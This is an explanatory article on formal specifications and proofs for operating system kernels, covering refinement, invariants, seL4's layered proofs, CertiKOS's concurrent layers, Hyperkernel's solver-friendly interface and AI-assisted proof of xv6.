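# Formal specifications for operating system kernels, drivers and hardware-facing code

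## What a kernel specification is and how code is proved to meet it

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege. It allocates memory and processor time to every other program on the machine, keeps programs from reading or damaging one another's data, and operates the disk, console and network card. A fault in an ordinary program usually stays inside that program, but there is nothing below the kernel to contain a kernel fault, so a single kernel bug can corrupt anything on the machine.

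A formal specification is a mathematical description of what each kernel operation must do. A person or an AI system can write a proof that the kernel's code meets the specification, and a computer program can check the proof. The proof covers every input and every state the kernel can reach, whereas a test covers one run. According to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026), the first kernel whose program was directly proved correct was Kit, about 300 lines of machine code for a virtual computer. seL4, with 8,700 lines of C, followed in 2009. The most recent large case is xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6 on a detailed model of the processor, with AI agents writing proofs.

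### The hardware that a kernel controls

A processor runs at one of several privilege levels. RISC-V, the open processor design on which xv6 runs, has three: machine mode, in which the processor starts; supervisor mode, where the kernel does most of its work; and user mode, for ordinary programs. If a program in user mode tries a privileged instruction, such as disabling interrupts, the processor abandons the instruction and jumps into the kernel. A program makes a system call when it needs something only the kernel can do. It puts its request in registers and executes a special instruction, which raises the privilege level and jumps to an entry point the kernel set beforehand. The kernel has to treat the arguments as potentially malicious, since any program can pass any value.

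Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the processor translates to physical ones using a page table, a structure that the kernel builds in memory for each process (a running program with its own memory). Translation works in pages of 4,096 bytes. In xv6 the table is a tree three levels deep with 512 entries in each node. The processor uses nine bits of the address at each level to pick an entry, and the last entry holds the number of a physical page and flags for reading, writing and executing. Isolation between two processes depends on their trees leading to different pages. Three extra memory reads for every access would be slow, so the processor keeps recent translations in a cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). A kernel that takes a page from one process and gives it to another must flush the old translation from the TLB, or the first process can keep writing to the page.

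The kernel operates a device by reading and writing its registers, which appear at fixed physical addresses like memory but behave differently. On the serial port that xv6 drives, for example, reading the receive register removes a character from a queue, and writing the transmit register sends one. A device can also raise an interrupt, which makes the processor stop its current work and run kernel code, sometimes in the middle of other kernel code. Many devices also use direct memory access (DMA). A disk controller, for example, copies a block straight into memory while the processor does other work.

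### A specification as a state machine

A specification has to describe all this without repeating the code. The usual form is a state machine: a set of abstract states and, for each operation, a rule for which state may follow which. The abstract state leaves out how the kernel arranges its data in memory. Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues (2017), in *Hyperkernel*, built a kernel modelled on xv6 and described its state with integers and maps. One integer is the number of the current process. One map takes a process and a file descriptor (the number by which a program refers to an open file) to a file, and others hold reference counts. Most of the system calls follow a single pattern. The kernel validates the arguments, and if they pass it moves to a new state and returns zero. Otherwise it returns an error code and the state does not change. Chang and Li (2026), in *BODHI*, write the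 pattern as a function:

f(S, x) → (φ, S′)

Here S is the current state, x the arguments, φ the precondition and S′ the next state, with S′ = S whenever φ is false.

A rule can allow several possible next states, unlike a function, which yields exactly one. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, first published in 2009, defines the scheduler at the abstract level as picking any runnable thread or the idle thread. This lets the implementation choose by priority, which it does. User programs are part of the same state machine. In the seL4 model, a step by a program may change anything that programs can access, in any way, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones.

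### Refinement

The code is a state machine too, with a much messier state made of bytes and registers. To compare the machines, whoever does the proof defines an abstraction relation R, which holds between an abstract state a and a concrete state c when c represents a. If the abstract file table is a map and the concrete one is an array of C structures, R is the statement that every lookup gives the same answer in both. Refinement is then the following condition, for all a, c and c′:

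R(a, c) ∧ Code(c, c′)  ⇒  ∃ a′. Spec(a, a′) ∧ R(a′, c′)

Under this condition, if concrete state c represents abstract state a (R relates the two), and the code steps from c to c′, then the specification allows a step from a to some state a′ that c′ represents. If the state after boot also represents a permitted starting state, the condition extends from single steps to whole runs. Klein and colleagues require R to be equality on everything visible from outside the kernel. Without that requirement, a careless or deliberately misleading choice of R could pair a wrong answer with a right one.

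The implication runs only from the code to the specification, so the code need not show every behaviour that the specification allows. For example, a scheduler with fixed priorities can refine one that picks freely. But a system call that loops forever never reaches any c′, so it meets the condition without doing anything useful. Termination must therefore be shown separately. Klein and colleagues proved it for every seL4 system call by reasoning about the abstract model, while Nelson and colleagues designed Hyperkernel without unbounded loops.

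In practice the condition usually fails for some states that the kernel never reaches, such as one in which a list of threads has a broken back pointer. Proofs exclude those states with invariants, which are properties that hold at the start and that every operation preserves. The proof may assume the invariant for c but must establish it again for c′. This takes a lot of work because each operation must be shown to preserve every invariant, including those about data structures it should not touch. When Klein and colleagues proved that seL4's detailed design refines its abstract specification, 80% of the effort went into invariants and 20% into the correspondence.

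### A worked example: mapping a page

Consider a system call map(p, v, g) that makes physical page g appear at virtual address v in process p. Let the abstract state contain a set Procs of live processes, a set Free of unused pages, and a partial map M from a process and a virtual address to a page. The precondition has four parts:

p ∈ Procs;  v is a multiple of 4,096 within user memory;  M(p, v) is undefined;  g ∈ Free

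When it holds, the effect of the call is:

M′(p, v) = g;  Free′ = Free \ {g};  the call returns 0

The frame condition lists what must stay as it was:

M′(q, w) = M(q, w) for every (q, w) ≠ (p, v);  Procs′ = Procs;  the rest of the state is unchanged

That leaves the error cases. If any part of the precondition fails, the entire state stays the same and the call returns an error code. When several parts fail at once, the author of the specification has to settle which code the program receives, or else accept any of them. (A real kernel would also check whether the caller has the right to change p's memory.)

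Frame conditions are easy to forget because programmers take them for granted. Without one, a map call that also erased another process's mappings would meet the specification. The length of a frame condition depends on the style of specification. In Hyperkernel, a specification copies the old state and alters a few fields, so everything else stays the same by default. The specification of *Atmosphere*, a kernel written in Rust (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), relates the state before a call to the state after it, so it must state explicitly what stays the same. Its rule for mmap, which maps a range of addresses, has clauses requiring that threads stay unchanged and that addresses outside the range do too. Other clauses require that the new pages were free before the call and that each address receives its own page.

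Now take the invariant that no page belongs to two processes:

M(p, v) = M(q, w)  ⇒  p = q

To check that map preserves the invariant, suppose that two entries of M′ lead to the same page. If both existed before the call, this contradicts the invariant for M. If one of them is new, its page is g, and the proof must show that no older entry led to g. The precondition guarantees only that g was in Free, and nothing so far connects Free with M. The author therefore has to add another invariant, that no page in Free appears in M. The map call preserves this one as well, because it removes g from Free. Real kernels need many such invariants, and seL4 ended up with about 80 on its detailed design. Invariants also record design decisions. In Atmosphere, several processes may map the same page to share memory, so the invariant that no two entries lead to the same page would be false there.

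The concrete state contains only the tree of page-table nodes, not M. The abstraction relation in Atmosphere requires that, for each entry in the abstract map, the processor's walk through the tree ends at the same physical address with the same permissions. For map, the proof must show that the code's writes to the tree change M at (p, v) and nowhere else. If the kernel takes a missing tree node from the same pool of free pages, then Free′ = Free \ {g} is wrong, and the specification must account for the extra page. For unmap, a relation defined over memory alone omits the TLB, so a kernel that never flushes old translations could still be proved correct. Klein and colleagues listed correct TLB flushing among their assumptions.

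### Full and partial specifications

The rules for map amount to a functional specification because they fix the result of the call in every case. Many useful specifications are partial, requiring only that the kernel never crashes, that it never touches memory outside its own objects, or that a driver releases each lock it takes. Klein and colleagues use a small C fragment to show how proof differs from testing. The fragment sets z to x/y if x < y, and to y/x otherwise. Two tests, with x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16, execute every line and every branch, but the fragment still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1. A partial specification that forbids division by zero exposes the bug, since no proof of it can succeed, but it doesn't define the correct value of z.

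A proof of full functional correctness also establishes many narrower properties, which for seL4 include the absence of buffer overflows, null pointer accesses and arithmetic exceptions. However, "full" is relative to the abstract state, and Klein and colleagues caution that their model may be too coarse to exclude covert channels, by which one program leaks information to another through side effects. The xv6 theorem constrains what the system may output but does not require it to output anything. It also does not cover noninterference, the property that one program's actions cannot change what another, isolated program observes.

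### Interactive provers and SMT-based verifiers

The tools for such proofs fall into two families. With interactive theorem provers, such as Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly Coq), the user supplies the argument and the tool checks every step. These provers don't limit the size of the state space or the kind of property that can be proved, but the proofs take a lot of work. The original seL4 proof, with its libraries, ran to 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. The user has to trust very little, because the part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small. Klein and colleagues estimate that an independent checker would take a few hundred lines of code.

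SMT-based verifiers use a solver such as Z3, a program that decides many logical formulas automatically. The verifier turns the code and specification into one formula, and the solver searches for a state and arguments that violate the specification. If none exist, the proof is done. Otherwise, the user gets a concrete failing case, such as the exact call after which a reference count is one too low. Hyperkernel needed no handwritten proofs, and Z3 checked all of it in about 15 minutes. However, the user has to shape the kernel and its formulas to suit the solver. Nelson and colleagues found that stating exclusive ownership as a comparison of any two objects, as in the invariant above, works badly in practice. They instead use a record of each resource's owner, which for the example gives owner(M(p, v)) = p.

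Verus, the Rust verifier used for Atmosphere, falls between these positions. Its users write specifications, hints and "ghost" variables, which exist only for the proof and are left out of the compiled code. Recursive structures such as trees are still awkward to verify because solvers have no native support for induction, so Chen and colleagues organised Atmosphere's proof to avoid induction.

Whatever the tool, the theorem is about a model, which has to be connected to the real machine. In security engineering, the trusted computing base is the part of a system that can bypass its security. In verification, it is everything the proof does not cover that must be right for the theorem to hold of the real machine. For seL4 in 2009, that included the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code. For Hyperkernel, it includes Z3, the verifier, the start-up code, the specification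 and the abstraction relation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed the compiler from the trusted computing base by proving their theorem about the bytes of the compiled kernel, but the Rocq checker and the model of the computer must still be trusted.

Proof checking matters for code written by AI systems because a checker accepts or rejects a proof without judging its style or trusting its author. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help produce about 1.6 million lines of Rocq for 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and they did not have to inspect the proofs because Rocq checks them. But a proof shows only that the code meets the specification supplied, and they stress that they proved one precise statement, not that xv6 is "bug-free". If the map specification lacked its frame condition, a checker would accept the kernel that erases other processes' mappings. The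 human work therefore shifts towards the specification, as Chang and Li observe of Hyperkernel's automated approach. In Atmosphere, the top-level description of the system calls takes 2,900 lines, against 6,000 lines of executable code, so a reader who wants to know what the proof establishes still has to read about half as many lines as the kernel's code contains.

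## How seL4 is specified from abstract model to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel: it contains only address spaces, threads, message passing, interrupt delivery and access control, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. It exists in four descriptions of increasing detail. An abstract specification defines what each system call does, a design specification fixes the data structures and algorithms, and below these are the C code and the machine code that the compiler produces. A separate proof connects each description to the next. Klein and colleagues covered the first three in 2009, for a 32-bit Arm processor, and the machine code followed in 2013. The kernel has changed a good deal since then. Even so, *The seL4 Proofs*, a guide by the seL4 Foundation, still refers readers to Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*,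 and describes its technical concepts as current.

### The abstract specification

The abstract state consists of sets, lists, trees, functions and records. This level is otherwise quite concrete. Klein and colleagues used 32-bit machine words instead of natural numbers and fixed the format of every argument and error report, so any kernel that refines the specification can run the same compiled programs.

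The scheduler's freedom to pick any runnable thread looks like this in the 2009 specification, in slightly simplified notation:

schedule = (pick t from all_active_tcbs; switch_to_thread t) OR switch_to_idle_thread

Both "pick" and OR are free choices, and all_active_tcbs is the set of threads able to run. The definition doesn't mention priorities, so no theorem about it can guarantee that an urgent thread runs first. It also allows the idle thread to run while other threads are waiting to run, so a kernel that idled forever would satisfy it. Anyone who relies on priorities has to read the design specification.

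The specification also leaves much of the hardware's behavior undefined. The kernel accesses the hardware through 16 functions, for operations such as flushing the TLB, masking an interrupt and reading a fault register. Klein and colleagues let most of these functions change their part of the machine state in almost any way, so the proof relies on fewer assumptions about the hardware.

### The design specification and the C code

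The kernel's programmers first wrote the design specification as a working prototype in Haskell, a functional language that makes side effects explicit. They linked it to a hardware simulator to run real user programs on it, including part of an embedded operating system. A tool then translated the Haskell into Isabelle. The proofs don't depend on the tool being correct, because they are about the Isabelle definitions it generated rather than the Haskell source.

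At this level the kernel's own behaviour is deterministic. The scheduler searches a set of queues, one for each priority, from the highest down. It removes any thread it meets that cannot run, and switches to the first that can, or to the idle thread if there is none. The proof that this refines the abstract scheduler must establish that the chosen thread belongs to all_active_tcbs. The scheduler's check shows that the thread can run, but an invariant must guarantee that the queue entry points to a thread and not to memory the kernel has since reused.

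Access control also changes form between the abstract and design specifications. A capability is a token that names a kernel object, such as a thread or a page of memory, and gives its holder certain rights over it. A program can derive a new capability from one it holds and pass it to another program. The abstract specification records these derivations as a tree, whereas the design specification uses a doubly linked list with level numbers. The design specification also limits a capability to 64 bits but leaves the layout of those bits to the C code.

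The programmers rewrote the kernel in C by hand. Haskell needs a run-time system much bigger than seL4, with a garbage collector that would be unsuitable for real-time use, and automatic translation would have ruled out most fine-tuning for speed. The C version of the queues is an array, ksReadyQueues. The function that changes a thread's priority works like this, in outline:

```
setPriority(t, new):
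    if t is in a queue:
        remove t from ksReadyQueues[old priority of t]
        if t can run:  add t to ksReadyQueues[new]
        else:          mark t as not queued
    priority of t = new
```

Klein and colleagues defined the meaning of C in Isabelle so that they could reason about the kernel's code. They modelled memory as a function from addresses to bytes and defined the layout of integers and structures on top of it. Every pointer access requires a proof that the pointer is aligned and not null.

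With M_A, M_E and M_C for the state machines of the abstract specification, the design specification (which Klein and colleagues call "executable") and the C code, the two theorems of 2009 are:

M_E refines M_A;  M_C refines M_E

Refinement is transitive, so M_C refines M_A. The three machines share one model of the hardware and user programs, and differ only in the steps the kernel takes.

### Hoare triples and global invariants

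The proofs break these theorems down into statements about single functions, called Hoare triples. A triple {P} f {Q} means that if P holds before f runs, Q holds afterwards. The directory *invariant abstract* in the public proof repository defines the invariants of the abstract specification and proves them in this form. For the scheduler the triple is:

{invs} schedule {λ_. invs}

The name invs stands for the conjunction of all the invariants, and "λ_." means that the claim holds whatever value the function returns. The triple describes only the states before and after the whole function, so an invariant may fail partway through. In setPriority, a runnable thread enters its new queue before the last line updates its recorded priority. Until that update, the thread's queue doesn't match its recorded priority, which is harmless as long as no other kernel code runs in between.

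The invariants fall into a few kinds. Those about memory require that every object is aligned to its size and that no two objects overlap. *Invariants H*, a file of definitions for the design specification, expresses this for an object of 2ⁿ bytes at address p roughly as:

p is a multiple of 2ⁿ;  no other object starts between p and p + 2ⁿ − 1

Typing invariants require references to point to objects of the right type. For example, every scheduler queue must contain only thread control blocks, the kernel's records of threads. The scheduler proof above relies on this fact. Other invariants describe the shape of lists or state simple facts that let programmers leave out a check, such as that the idle thread is never blocked.

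Invariants about capabilities are the most intricate. Every object in use must have a capability that covers it, at the right place in the derivation structure. Klein and colleagues also proved that an object in use and its capability together contain enough information to find everything that refers to the object. Before the kernel returns memory to a program, it must check that nothing still refers to that memory. These invariants let it do so by comparing neighbouring pointers instead of searching the whole system.

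The work is so large because almost none of these properties can be proved alone. A function that edits the capability list relies on objects not overlapping, and a function that creates objects relies on the capability list to know which memory is free. This is a bigger problem for a microkernel than its size suggests, because its few functions depend heavily on one another. Klein and colleagues proved about 75 invariants on the abstract specification in addition to the 80 or so on the design, but they needed no new ones for the C code. As a result, the step from abstract specification to design took almost three times the effort of the step from design to C. They later added a faster way to reply to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions about how capabilities are used, and repairing the proof took 17% of the original proof effort.

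### A kernel designed for proof

The design of seL4 keeps the invariants manageable, mainly by preventing kernel code from interrupting itself. If kernel code gives up the processor partway through an operation, it must first leave the state fit for anything that might run next, and whatever runs must leave the state fit for the original code to resume. seL4 avoids most such cases by handling one event at a time, from entry to exit, on a single stack with interrupts mostly disabled.

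Disabling interrupts throughout would make the kernel useless for real-time work, because destroying an object can take almost unlimited time. The programmers therefore placed a few points in long operations where the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt. If it finds one, it returns to the boundary with user code, handles the interrupt there and restarts the operation, rechecking every precondition. It stores the progress of an unfinished destruction in the last capability to the object, so the repeated call continues where the earlier one stopped.

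Page faults, another potential source of interruption, cannot occur inside the kernel because all the memory it uses for its own data is mapped into every address space. Device drivers run as user programs and receive interrupts as messages, except for the timer driver, which runs inside the kernel.

Memory management is also mostly outside the kernel. At boot, seL4 gives all free memory to the first user program, which allocates it for page tables, thread records or ordinary pages. Heiser's 2026 overview, also titled *seL4*, points out that the kernel therefore has no heap and cannot run out of memory. The kernel proof only has to show that each new object fits inside a free region and overlaps nothing else, not that the allocation policy makes sense. But a bad policy can bring down the system, so the program that sets it remains part of the trusted computing base and needs separate verification.

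The C code follows rules as well. Programmers may not take the address of a local variable, because the proofs assume that local variables are separate from the rest of memory. This was the most far-reaching restriction, since C programs commonly use such addresses to return large results. The rules also exclude goto, calls through function pointers, and switch cases that fall through to the next. The kernel packs many values into single machine words, and a small tool generates the code that does this, along with its specification and proof.

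### Defects found by proof and by testing

While proving that the design refines the abstract specification, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the design. About half were related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as a missing check on user input or a side effect that broke an invariant halfway through an operation. The other half made the proof easier.

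The proof about the C code then uncovered 160 bugs, 16 of which had already been found by testing, early use and static analysis. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that a programmer had forgotten to update after a change, but many could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. None was a deeper algorithmic error, because the C code followed a very precise design in which the earlier proof had already exposed such errors. The result is good evidence that careful programmers, working from an exact design and with ordinary testing, still leave many faults in under 10,000 lines of C. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, though, since longer testing would presumably have found more than 16 bugs.

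### From C to machine code

The 2009 theorem applies to C as modelled in Isabelle, but the compiler might contain a bug or interpret an ambiguous part of the C standard differently from the model. Sewell, Myreen and Klein addressed both problems in 2013 with translation validation. They checked the compiler's output for one particular build of the kernel instead of proving the compiler correct, which would be a huge task for GCC.

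Their tools use a formal model of the processor's instruction set to turn the machine code into mathematical functions inside HOL4, another theorem prover. SMT solvers then compare each function with Isabelle's model of the corresponding C function. The process is automatic. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, the comparison usually fails if the compiler has a defect, and the team then corrects or avoids the problem. If the C model contains the same defect, the comparison succeeds, but the result is still sound because the rest of the proof has taken the odd behaviour into account. Neither the compiler nor the C model therefore has to be correct, and the only import that requires trust is that of the real binary into the theorem prover.

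According to Heiser's *The seL4 Report* (2022), the team extended the method to 64-bit RISC-V in May 2021, eleven months after finishing the C proof for that processor. RISC-V International, the organisation behind the processor design, announced it as the first such result for any 64-bit architecture. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists the binary proof only for one 32-bit Arm board, so the 2021 result may not cover the current release on RISC-V.

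### Which versions carry which proofs

Each proof applies to one configuration, meaning a processor type with particular features switched on. The table combines *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, as of early October 2026. The fast path is a hand-optimised shortcut for the most common messages, and hypervisor mode lets seL4 host other operating systems.

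| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 32-bit (Sabre Lite board) | yes, with fast path | yes | yes |
| Arm 32-bit, hypervisor mode | yes, with fast path | not listed | not listed |
| Arm 64-bit (AArch64), hypervisor mode | yes, with fast path | yes, completed 2026 | not listed |
| RISC-V 64-bit | yes, fast path in progress | yes | announced 2021, not listed |
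| x86 64-bit | yes, without fast path | not listed | not listed |
| RISC-V 64-bit, mixed-criticality | yes, completed 2026 | not listed | not listed |
| Arm 32-bit, mixed-criticality | design only, C in progress | not listed | not listed |
| Multicore, any processor | no | no | no |

Both results of 2026 come from Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification. One is the confidentiality proof for AArch64, which completed the security proofs for that processor. The other is the RISC-V proof of the mixed-criticality version (MCS), which gives each task a strict limit on processor time. A network driver, for example, might receive 2 microseconds in every 10, so that it can interrupt a control loop without making the loop miss its deadline. This feature changed much of the kernel and its interface, and in March 2026 Heiser still expected the verification to finish in 2027.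 Proofcraft finished the RISC-V proof earlier than that but has yet to carry it over to AArch64.

seL4 also runs on many more boards than the proofs cover. Slides from the seL4 Foundation in 2024 counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. Since then, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap*, verification support has become available for all Arm platforms, and the project plans to finish automating such ports by the third quarter of 2027.

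Multicore is the largest gap, because most current processors have several cores. The proofs assume that a system call runs without interference, but a second core sharing the kernel's memory could change that memory between any two instructions. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) therefore qualifies the description of seL4 as the world's most highly assured kernel with the footnote "only when running on a single core". The project is addressing this with a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 with separate resources, so much of the single-core reasoning should still apply. The roadmap schedules the multikernel proof for the third quarter of 2028. Riverside Research, a US non-profit, has instead built a prototype in which one core runs the kernel and the other cores forward their system calls to it (*seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*). Its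 developers have only a preliminary idea of how to prove it correct.

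## CertiKOS, Hyperkernel and kernels written in Rust

The seL4 proofs cover only a single core, but a verified multicore kernel has existed since Gu, Shao and colleagues published *CertiKOS* (2016). CertiKOS is a framework for dividing a kernel into thin layers and proving each layer separately. Hyperkernel's system calls are simple enough for a solver to check without handwritten proofs. The most recent kernels use Rust, whose compiler already tracks which code may use which memory. All three approaches make the proof easier, but each has drawbacks for the kernel's design, for the programs that run on it, or in the amount of code that users must trust.

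### Layers in CertiKOS

Most seL4 invariants concern the whole kernel, so a change to one function can break proofs about many others. CertiKOS limits such breakage by hiding data. *Deep Specifications and Certified Abstraction Layers* (Gu, Koenig and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that a programmer can understand software built on a layer by knowing only the layer's interface. In CertiKOS, an interface is a small abstract machine with the processor's ordinary instructions, some abstract objects and operations on those objects. A module is the code that implements one interface using the one below it.

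The main kernel built this way, mC2, manages physical pages and page tables in separate modules. A simplified page allocator shows how a layer works. The lower interface, L₀, offers plain memory. Part of it holds an allocation table AT, an array with one entry per physical page, where 0 means free. The function palloc scans AT for the first 0, changes it to 1 and returns the page's number. The higher interface, L₁, has no AT. It has a set Free of page numbers, and palloc is a single operation with this rule:

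if Free is empty, return an error and change nothing;  otherwise return g = min(Free), with Free′ = Free \ {g}

The relation R between the two levels is:

g ∈ Free  ⇔  AT[g] = 0,  for every page g

The proof must show that the loop over AT has the effect given by the rule. With s for a state of the lower machine and t for a state of the higher one, the condition is:

R(s, t) ∧ (t → t′)  ⇒  ∃ s′. (s →* s′) ∧ R(s′, t′)

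So if s represents t, and the specification takes one step from t to t′, then the code can run for some number of steps and reach a state that represents t′. This condition starts from the specification, whereas the refinement condition for seL4 starts from the code. Both conditions give the same guarantee here because the lower machine is deterministic. The code has only one possible run, so that run must be the one that matches the specification.

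Code above L₁ cannot access AT, because L₁ has no operation that reads or writes that memory. The page-table module calls palloc when it needs a page for a new tree node, and its proof uses only the rule about Free. The module's interface, L₂, hides the tree and provides a map from virtual addresses to pages. Replacing the scan of AT with a faster search for the same page would require redoing the allocator's proof, but not the page table's.

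Gu, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels*, describe how such layers add up to one theorem about the whole kernel K. For every program P:

behaviours of P and K together on the x86 machine  ⊆  behaviours of P alone on L_mC2

The topmost interface, L_mC2, offers the system calls as operations. The property is called contextual refinement because it must hold in every context, meaning for any program that runs on top. If a program could read AT directly, it could observe something that does not exist in L₁, and the theorem would fail. Because the theorem covers every program, anyone proving a fact about an application can reason from L_mC2 without reading the kernel's code. The system call specification is 450 lines of Rocq, and the x86 model at the bottom is 943. People have to review both, since nothing else checks them.

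Most of mC2 is written in C and compiled with CompCertX, a version of the verified compiler CompCert. Proofs about the C code therefore also hold for the compiled assembly, and only the step from assembly to machine code relies on an unverified tool.

### Fine-grained locks

With several CPUs, palloc no longer behaves like a single operation. Two CPUs could read AT[g] = 0 at the same moment and both take page g. The simplest fix is one lock for the whole kernel, but mC2 uses fine-grained locks, each protecting one data structure, so two CPUs can run kernel code at once as long as they use different structures. The proof must therefore cover every order in which the CPUs' instructions might interleave.

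Gu and colleagues verify code that runs on several CPUs by reasoning about one CPU at a time. Every operation on shared data adds an event to a log, and replaying the log from the initial state gives the current state of the data. The other CPUs appear in the proof only as a function, called the environment context, that takes the log so far and returns the events those CPUs add next. The proof about one CPU must hold for every environment context that obeys certain rules. A separate step checks that each CPU's events obey the rules assumed in the proofs about the others.

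The basic lock in mC2 works like a numbered queue in a shop. In outline, with t for the next ticket and n for the number at the counter:

```
acquire:
    my_t = t;  t = t + 1        (one atomic instruction)
    while n ≠ my_t:  wait
    pull

release:
    push
    n = n + 1
```

Drawing a ticket is atomic, so no two waiting CPUs hold the same number. The operations pull and push exist only in the proof. In its model, each CPU has a local copy of every shared block of memory, and at any moment either the shared block or one of the copies is valid. A pull makes the CPU's copy valid, and a push makes the shared block valid again. If a CPU pulls a block that another CPU holds, or uses a copy that isn't valid, the model has no next step. Proving that this never happens proves that the code has no data races, which are unsynchronised accesses to the same memory.

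The model also removes most interleavings. Between a pull and the matching push, no other CPU can affect the block, so the exact timing of other CPUs' events doesn't matter. Gu and colleagues therefore let other CPUs act only immediately before a pull, a push or an atomic instruction.

Every CPU waiting for a lock must also eventually acquire it. If the hardware runs each CPU within f steps and every lock holder releases the lock within m steps, the waiting loop ends within f × m × c iterations, where c is the number of CPUs. Once this bound is proved, the next interface can replace the loop with one event, "acquire". One layer higher, a function that takes the lock, updates a structure and releases the lock also becomes a single event, so it can again be specified by a simple rule like the one for palloc. The theorem about mC2 also guarantees that every system call eventually returns.

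The first version of this lock passed all the team's tests, but the proof exposed a bug. The loop waited while n < my_t instead of n ≠ my_t. Ticket numbers have 32 bits, so the count wraps to 0 after about four billion acquisitions. A CPU that draws ticket 0 doesn't wait, because n is never less than 0, and can take the lock while another CPU holds it. The team also found that a queue design in a popular operating systems textbook could leave a thread asleep forever.

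Layering constrains the design, since kernel modules often depend on one another in circles, and developers have to remove these circular dependencies before they can give each module its own layer. mC2 also lacks a verified storage system, and its hardware model is too small to cover the boot loader, processor initialisation or a disk driver. The proofs assume that all CPUs see atomic operations in the same order. Gu and colleagues expect the result to carry over to the weaker ordering of real x86 processors, but they haven't proved it.

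### Finite interfaces in Hyperkernel

The handwritten proofs for mC2's concurrency features alone take about 50,000 lines. Nelson and colleagues avoided such proofs in Hyperkernel by changing what system calls do. Their verifier has to write out every path through the code as a formula, so they required the kernel's interface to be finite, meaning that the number of steps in any call has a small upper limit that doesn't grow with the size of any kernel table.

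The Unix call dup breaks this rule. Under POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, dup(oldfd) makes a second descriptor for an open file and gives it the lowest unused number. The kernel must check that every lower number is taken, so the work grows with the size of the descriptor table. Hyperkernel's version is dup(oldfd, newfd). The program chooses the new number, and the kernel checks only whether that number is free. Chen and colleagues point out that open has the same drawback, since the caller must name the descriptor number it wants instead of receiving one. A library can hide this from ordinary programs, but it must track which numbers are free.

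The rest of the interface follows the same idea. To allocate memory, a program names a page and the kernel checks that the page is free. Extending the page table takes four system calls, one for each level, and mmap becomes a library function built from them. The kernel replaces fork and exec, which copy a process and load a new program into it, with a call that creates a minimal process with three pages, and libraries do the rest. When a process dies, other programs reclaim its pages through further calls, because a loop inside the kernel that freed them all would not be finite.

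Hyperkernel moves some bugs out of the kernel without removing them. Nelson and colleagues examined eight bugs that the developers of xv6 fixed between January 2016 and July 2017, leaving aside two that involved locks. Five could not occur in Hyperkernel. The other three were in the part of exec that loads a program file. Hyperkernel puts that code in a library, where similar bugs are still possible but cannot damage the kernel.

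The design also relies on the processor's support for virtual machines. Each process runs as a guest, with page tables separate from the kernel's. In the kernel's address space, every virtual address equals its physical address, so the proof doesn't have to translate the kernel's pointers. The drawbacks are slower system calls and more unverified start-up code.

### Symbolic execution and Z3 queries

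The verifier works on LLVM code, an intermediate language that the compiler produces between C and machine code. Its rules are much simpler than C's. The verifier runs each system call symbolically, using symbols for the arguments and the initial contents of memory. It follows both sides of every branch and unrolls every loop. This produces a formula for the final state in terms of the initial one. If a loop has no bound, the process never finishes and verification fails.

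The verifier adds a condition for each operation that could go wrong, for example that a divisor is not zero. When the code reads a device register or memory open to DMA, the verifier introduces a new symbol that can have any value, so the proof holds whatever the device returns.

For a state a of the specification, a state c of the code and arguments x, the query to Z3 concerns this formula:

I(c) ∧ a ~ c  ⇒  I(f_impl(c, x)) ∧ f_spec(a, x) ~ f_impl(c, x)

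The symbol I denotes the invariant on the kernel's data structures, and ~ denotes the abstraction relation, which Nelson and colleagues write as a short Python function. The two f's are the code and the specification. The general refinement condition requires some abstract next state to exist, and a solver would have to search for it. Here the specification is a function, so it determines that state.

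### Two specifications

The state-machine specification behind f_spec takes 804 lines of Python. It can contain mistakes of its own, and code that copies a mistake will still refine it. Nelson and colleagues therefore wrote a second, declarative specification of 263 lines. It lists properties P that must survive every operation:

P(a)  ⇒  P(f_spec(a, x))

One such property is that no descriptor refers to a file whose reference count is zero. Others state that a process can write only to pages it owns.

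The second specification exposed several errors during development. Some system calls treated a slot in the file table as free when its reference count was zero, whereas others checked whether its type was "none", and the kernel didn't always update the two fields together. The state-machine specification had the same fault, so refinement held, but the reference-count property exposed it. Declarative properties also exposed two errors in calls that manage the IOMMU, the hardware unit that limits which memory a device can reach. One of these errors let a device keep a reference to page tables that the kernel had already reclaimed. These cases show that code can match a detailed specification exactly while both contain the same error, and that a few general properties are a useful second check.

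General properties are harder for the solver, though, because they often involve counting. The full rule for reference counts is:

refcnt(r) = |{o : own(o) = r}|

Here own(o) is the resource that object o refers to. Solvers handle the size of a set badly, so the verifier states the same fact through a reordering π of the objects for each resource:

own(π(r, i)) = r  ⇔  i < refcnt(r)

The first refcnt(r) objects in this order are exactly those that refer to r. π must also have an inverse, so that it lists every object exactly once. Serval, a later verification tool, uses the same encoding, according to the project page by Nelson and colleagues.

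The proof covers 50 handlers for system calls, exceptions and interrupts. On a single core, Z3 takes about 12 minutes to verify refinement and 33 to verify the declarative properties. Nelson and colleagues saw no noticeable increase in verification time when they raised the maximum number of pages a hundredfold, which is good evidence that the finite interface keeps verification time from growing with the size of the kernel's state.

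The kernel runs on one processor core and has no threads, shared pages or Unix file permissions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the scheduler eventually runs every process, and it assumes that the invariants hold when the kernel starts. The start-up code checks this assumption by running the function that defines the invariant I before the first user program begins, and halts the kernel if the check fails.

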